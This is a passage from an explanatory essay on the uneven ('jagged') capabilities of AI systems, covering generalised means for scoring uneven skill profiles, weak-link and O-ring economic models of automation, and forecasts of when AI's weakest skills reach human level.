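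Longer problems caused a similar difficulty. In a small experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, the student acquired 93 to 96% of its teacher's improvement on problems of the length used in training, but only 76 to 86% on longer ones. Wang and colleagues found that combining a better teacher with broader training data removed the losses on harder mathematics in their larger experiments. Developers can therefore probably reduce this limitation, but they have to test the combinations as well as the parts.

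### What the "no free lunch" theorems rule out

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more general objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a truly general intelligence is impossible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready extended to search problems in 1997.

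Suppose a program has to guess yes or no for two new cases, and all four combinations of correct answers are equally likely. If it guesses yes twice, it gets two, one, one or none right across the four combinations, for an average of one. Every other pair of guesses has the same average. More generally, if every possible pattern is equally likely, past examples contain no information about new ones, and no learning method does better than any other on average.

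The real world, by contrast, has regularities. Objects that fell yesterday fall today, and code that fails a test usually fails it again. A learning method can use these regularities to do better than others on every task people care about, while doing worse on vast numbers of random patterns nobody needs to predict. The theorems also apply to human learning, so they don't show that machines must remain behind people at any particular task.

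Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument, based on limited resources. If a specialist and a generalist have the same computing power, the specialist can use all of it on one task. They doubt that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry would match the best protein-folding system, unless it was internally specialised. They also point to negative transfer, in which tasks compete for the network's limited capacity.

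Suppose reaching the human level in a field takes one unit of computing power. A generalist with 1,000 units and 100 fields can use ten units on each and beat people in all of them, though a specialist that uses all 1,000 units on one field will probably beat the generalist there. Real fields don't all need the same amount of computing power, and more computing power can't always make up for missing feedback. Ability in some fields also improves performance in others, which is how Wu and colleagues' merged model could beat their mathematics specialist.

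The disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" means. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but says LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. By "general", Hassabis means that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real minds have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

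Their own goal is close to raising every capability uniformly. They want AI that can adapt to exceed people "at any task humans can do", and they would measure it by how quickly it learns. AI would have to be able to pass the human level in each field, though no single system would need every skill at once. They therefore object mainly to putting everything in one model, and a company could use several specialized models instead.

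### Whether the unevenness will last

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI systems to remain uneven in their capabilities. They describe this unevenness as a structural property of current designs and training methods, and suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may increase it by pushing models toward specific goals. More varied original training data might reduce it. Nobody has yet established how each method affects a model's strengths and weaknesses, so they recommend measuring this.

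They also consider the opposite possibility, that unevenness is temporary because a sufficiently advanced system might improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses. They say this might be true "by definition", which weakens it as a prediction. If a system counts as sufficiently advanced only after it has removed its weaknesses, the claim is no reason to expect anyone to build one.

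A more testable version is that AI systems will get better at finding and correcting particular weaknesses. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's automated researchers found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, although people had chosen the behaviours and supplied the tests. Without such help, a system would also have to identify its own weaknesses, find a reliable way to measure them and correct them without damaging its other skills.

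Companies already fix some weak capabilities when these start to cost them money. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI models could analyse documents before they could make good slides, because the pictures they produced were poor and contained garbled words. After Google released a much better image model in late 2025, its software could produce whole presentations. Companies that work this way improve the weakest commercially important skills first and may neglect others for years.

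Both positions in the DeepMind paper are compatible with machines overtaking people in every capability. A system could be slightly better than people at business strategy and thousands of times better at arithmetic, and its capabilities would still be extremely uneven. To become better at strategy, it would need some way to find out which strategies work. Greater intelligence might let it learn more from each result or build a better simulation, but it would still have to wait to see how competitors responded.

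## Which part of an uneven profile a forecast should use

If AI systems stay uneven, two forecasters can agree about every skill and still disagree about when machines will overtake people, because one might look at the average skill and the other at the weakest (the floor) or the strongest (the peak). On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of ten, so its average was 5.7, its floor 0 and its peak 10.

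### One formula for the average, the floor and the peak

All three are cases of the generalised mean. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

(Σ*x*ᵢ^*p* / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* sets how far a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The lower *p* is, the more weight low scores get. If *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores.

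| *p* | Name | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with its zero raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Highest score | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 4.9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 3.7 |
| Minus infinity | Lowest score | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5's zero was for long-term memory storage. One more point for either memory storage or general knowledge would raise the arithmetic mean by 0.1, but only the point for memory storage would raise the geometric mean, from 0 to 4.9.

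The arithmetic mean is suitable when skills can substitute for one another. A tutoring company that uses one model for ten equally popular subjects loses about a tenth of its business if the model is very bad at one of them. The geometric mean is better when a task requires every skill. An assistant can't run an office if it immediately forgets who its clients are, even if it writes excellent letters.

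The geometric mean is very sensitive to how scores near zero are treated. If graders had given GPT-5 half a point because ChatGPT could save notes, its geometric mean would have been 4.5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces each zero with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A replacement a million times smaller would have given 4%. The paper's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The paper notes that 24% is fairly close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on a set of abstract puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

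### When most of a job gets faster

Amdahl's law also applies when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does nine of them 100 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to about five minutes, but the last hour is unchanged, so the whole job is only about 9 times faster. Extending the hundredfold speedup to half of the remaining hour would make the whole job about 17 times faster, a much larger gain than making the AI even faster at its original part. The overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the speedups of the parts, weighted by how long each part originally took, so the part that speeds up least matters most.

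The quality of a job can also depend on its weakest part. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described an "O-ring" model of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If someone does each of ten tasks 99% as well as possible, the result is 90% as good as it could be. If the quality of one task then falls to 50%, the result falls to 46%. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

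*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to AI. When a machine takes over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the others and do them better. Good work by the machine also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so workers' incomes can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk to its separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

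However, firms don't always keep a person for the step that AI does worst. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a sequence of necessary steps. A firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI also does the steps before and after it. For example, a person might be better at checking a report, but a firm whose AI writes and formats the report might have the AI check it too, to avoid interrupting the work. Demirer and colleagues find this pattern in existing automation, where AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Firms might therefore automate a whole job before the AI's weakest skill reaches human level.

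An average score can also mislead a user whose tasks are entirely separate. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that an AI system does worse for an organisation than on a benchmark if the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. An earlier version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system can do correctly, and longer spans between them are riskier. If the spans alternate between two and eight metres, their average length is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. If they can safely cross only spans of up to six metres, the five-metre average will give them false confidence.

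Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to one and four metres, but the longer ones would still make up 80% of the walker's distance. In this model, scaling up AI makes it more reliable without making it relatively more even. That result depends on adding pylons everywhere in proportion. A company that added pylons only in the middle of the eight-metre spans would make the bridge more even.

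### How much weak links slow economic growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a generalised mean to estimate how AI might affect a whole economy. They set *p* using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another:

*p* = (σ − 1)/σ

Their main value for σ is 0.3, which makes *p* about −2.3. When *p* is negative, the economy has "weak links", because even an unlimited amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

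Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider tasks worth a third of GDP, or roughly half of workers' pay. The effect of infinite productivity in those tasks depends heavily on σ. It would raise GDP by just under 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5, but would multiply it by 3.4 if σ is 0.75. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital substitutes for labour, but past data may be a poor guide to work that only people have ever done.

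There is some historical evidence that breadth matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with the same improvements in machines. The lost share falls to 57% with σ at 0.1. By either estimate, most of the growth depended on using machines for more kinds of work. To estimate when businesses automated each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call "heroic".

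Jones and Tonetti then project growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business, annual growth reaches about 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth is close to 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at the other 95% would multiply output by only 3.6 (with σ at 0.3). Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

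The last few tasks may also take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from production helps automate more tasks. In this model, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, even when automation is eventually complete. If that share were 1 divided by the number of years, for instance, it would be 10% after ten years but would take a century to reach 1%.

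### When the weakest skill reaches the human level

One Useful Thing discusses a picture by Tomas Pueyo in which AI ability grows outward past human ability. The picture suggests that if AI stays uneven, then by the time its weakest skill reaches the human level, its other skills will be well above it. The first system that can do everything people can do would therefore already be far better than people at most of it.

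AI systems are already better than people at some skills. If they keep those skills while improving the weaker ones, a system whose weakest skill matches people will be better than people at the others. How much better depends on how uneven the system still is and how many skills the comparison includes.

Suppose a system's skills vary independently around its own average, with a standard deviation equal to one human standard deviation. With ten skills, the weakest is typically 1.5 standard deviations below the system's average and the strongest 1.5 above it. So when the weakest skill matches the average person's, the strongest is about 3 standard deviations above the human average. With a hundred skills, the strongest is about 5 above. If developers halved the variation between skills before then, these gaps would be half as large.

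The two Google models that Morris and colleagues used as an example provide a rough test of this inference. On visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.47 above it. If mathematics and visual reasoning improved proportionally between the two models, mathematics would have been about 2.2 standard deviations above the average competition entrant when visual reasoning reached the human average. The inference holds in this case, even though the newer model had a more uniform profile.

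With only those two skills on the list, AI reached the human level at its weakest skill in 2025. Adding long-term memory delays that date. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a benchmark in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, to test whether they learn from their mistakes, and reported little evidence that they do. Adding physical skills such as plumbing would probably delay the date further, and AI would probably be even stronger at the other skills by then.

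The inference also has limits for simple skills. People can read a clock correctly almost every time, so an AI system can't be much more accurate than they are, though it can be faster. The strongest version of the inference, that AI will be vastly better than people at nearly everything once its last weakness disappears, holds only if its abilities are still very uneven at that point and the skills leave plenty of room for improvement.

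### Strong skills that matter before then

Morris and colleagues measure progress towards general intelligence by a system's weakest skills, but they think its strongest skills could transform society long before all its skills are strong. They add that a system probably needs at least some memory and planning to have much effect, however good it is at mathematics.

Computer security may be an early example. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic and its partners had already been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities, though the increase doesn't prove that AI found most of them. An AI system evidently doesn't need lasting memory to find many vulnerabilities.

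Weak links can make harmful uses of AI arrive sooner than beneficial ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that breaking one link in a chain can do a lot of damage. A bank needs its computers, staff and payment systems all to work, but an attacker may need to disable only one of them. An AI system that was superhuman at software engineering could help such an attacker without being good at anything else a bank does. However, Morris and colleagues argue that complex attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for example, also requires reasoning and specialist knowledge. For a particular danger, then, the relevant floor is the weakest of the skills the attack requires, after counting whatever the attackers can do themselves.

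Strong coding skills could also help improve an AI system's weakest skills by speeding up AI research. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found engineering to be a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, so AI might help even if it had few good research ideas. But the rest of the work would still limit the gain, and research as a whole has probably sped up much less so far than coding has. Faster research would also do little to improve a weak skill if researchers lacked good data or a reliable way to test it.

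### What forecasters do about unevenness

Adam Khoja estimates a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by the end of 2028. This is a forecast about an average, but a score that high also guarantees a minimum on each ability. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, so a system with a total of 95 must score at least five on all of them. A system could score 90 with a zero on one ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if that ability were long-term memory storage, the system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

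They also define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after one that matches a well-educated adult at everything. One could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, another could do all AI research and development without people, and a third could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. It makes sense to forecast these separately because each requires different skills, and a system could have the skills for cyberattacks years before it could do a plumber's job.

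Other forecasts give separate dates for separate abilities. Under the four-axis model, AI systems reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic work by mid-2027, though the second date is based on very few human scores. *AI 2027* instead starts from a peak in the profile, with a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman at coding, speeds up AI research and then overtakes people in other fields.

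Economists tend to emphasise the weakest links, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of their disagreement with AI companies to this. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses, partly because it expects earlier automation. The March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper has about 10%. A forecaster could accept Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links and still forecast much faster growth by assuming that AI will remove those links sooner.

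### Copies and the missing skill

Making more copies of an uneven system helps a lot if people can supply the skill it lacks. One Useful Thing describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, thorough summaries of medical research. This took two days, compared with about 12 years of work by traditional methods. The model could not email other scientists to ask for unpublished data, but a person could easily do that.

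People's time then limits how much the copies can do. If a ten-hour job still needs one hour from a person, a thousand people with enough copies can finish ten times as many jobs as they could alone. Further copies add nothing, because nobody is free to do the human part of the extra jobs. Reducing the human part of each job to six minutes would allow another tenfold increase.

Some missing skills are hard for people to supply. If a system thinks 50 times faster than a person but forgets what it learned yesterday, it will lose most of its speed if it has to keep stopping for someone to remind it. Running more copies can help if the system sometimes succeeds at the task and a reliable check can pick out the successful attempts, but it won't help if no copy can do the task.

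When AI acquires the missing skill, copying could make the effect sudden. In the ten-hour job, the number of people limits output until AI can do the last hour. After that, output depends on computing power, and a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would miss the jump. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI systems with more even abilities might similarly have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than workers, and then replace workers quickly.

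Other delays would remain even if AI had every human skill. One Useful Thing gives the example of clinical trials, which need patients to take a drug and doctors to monitor what happens. More copies of an AI could design more drugs and plan more trials, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow its patients for five years.
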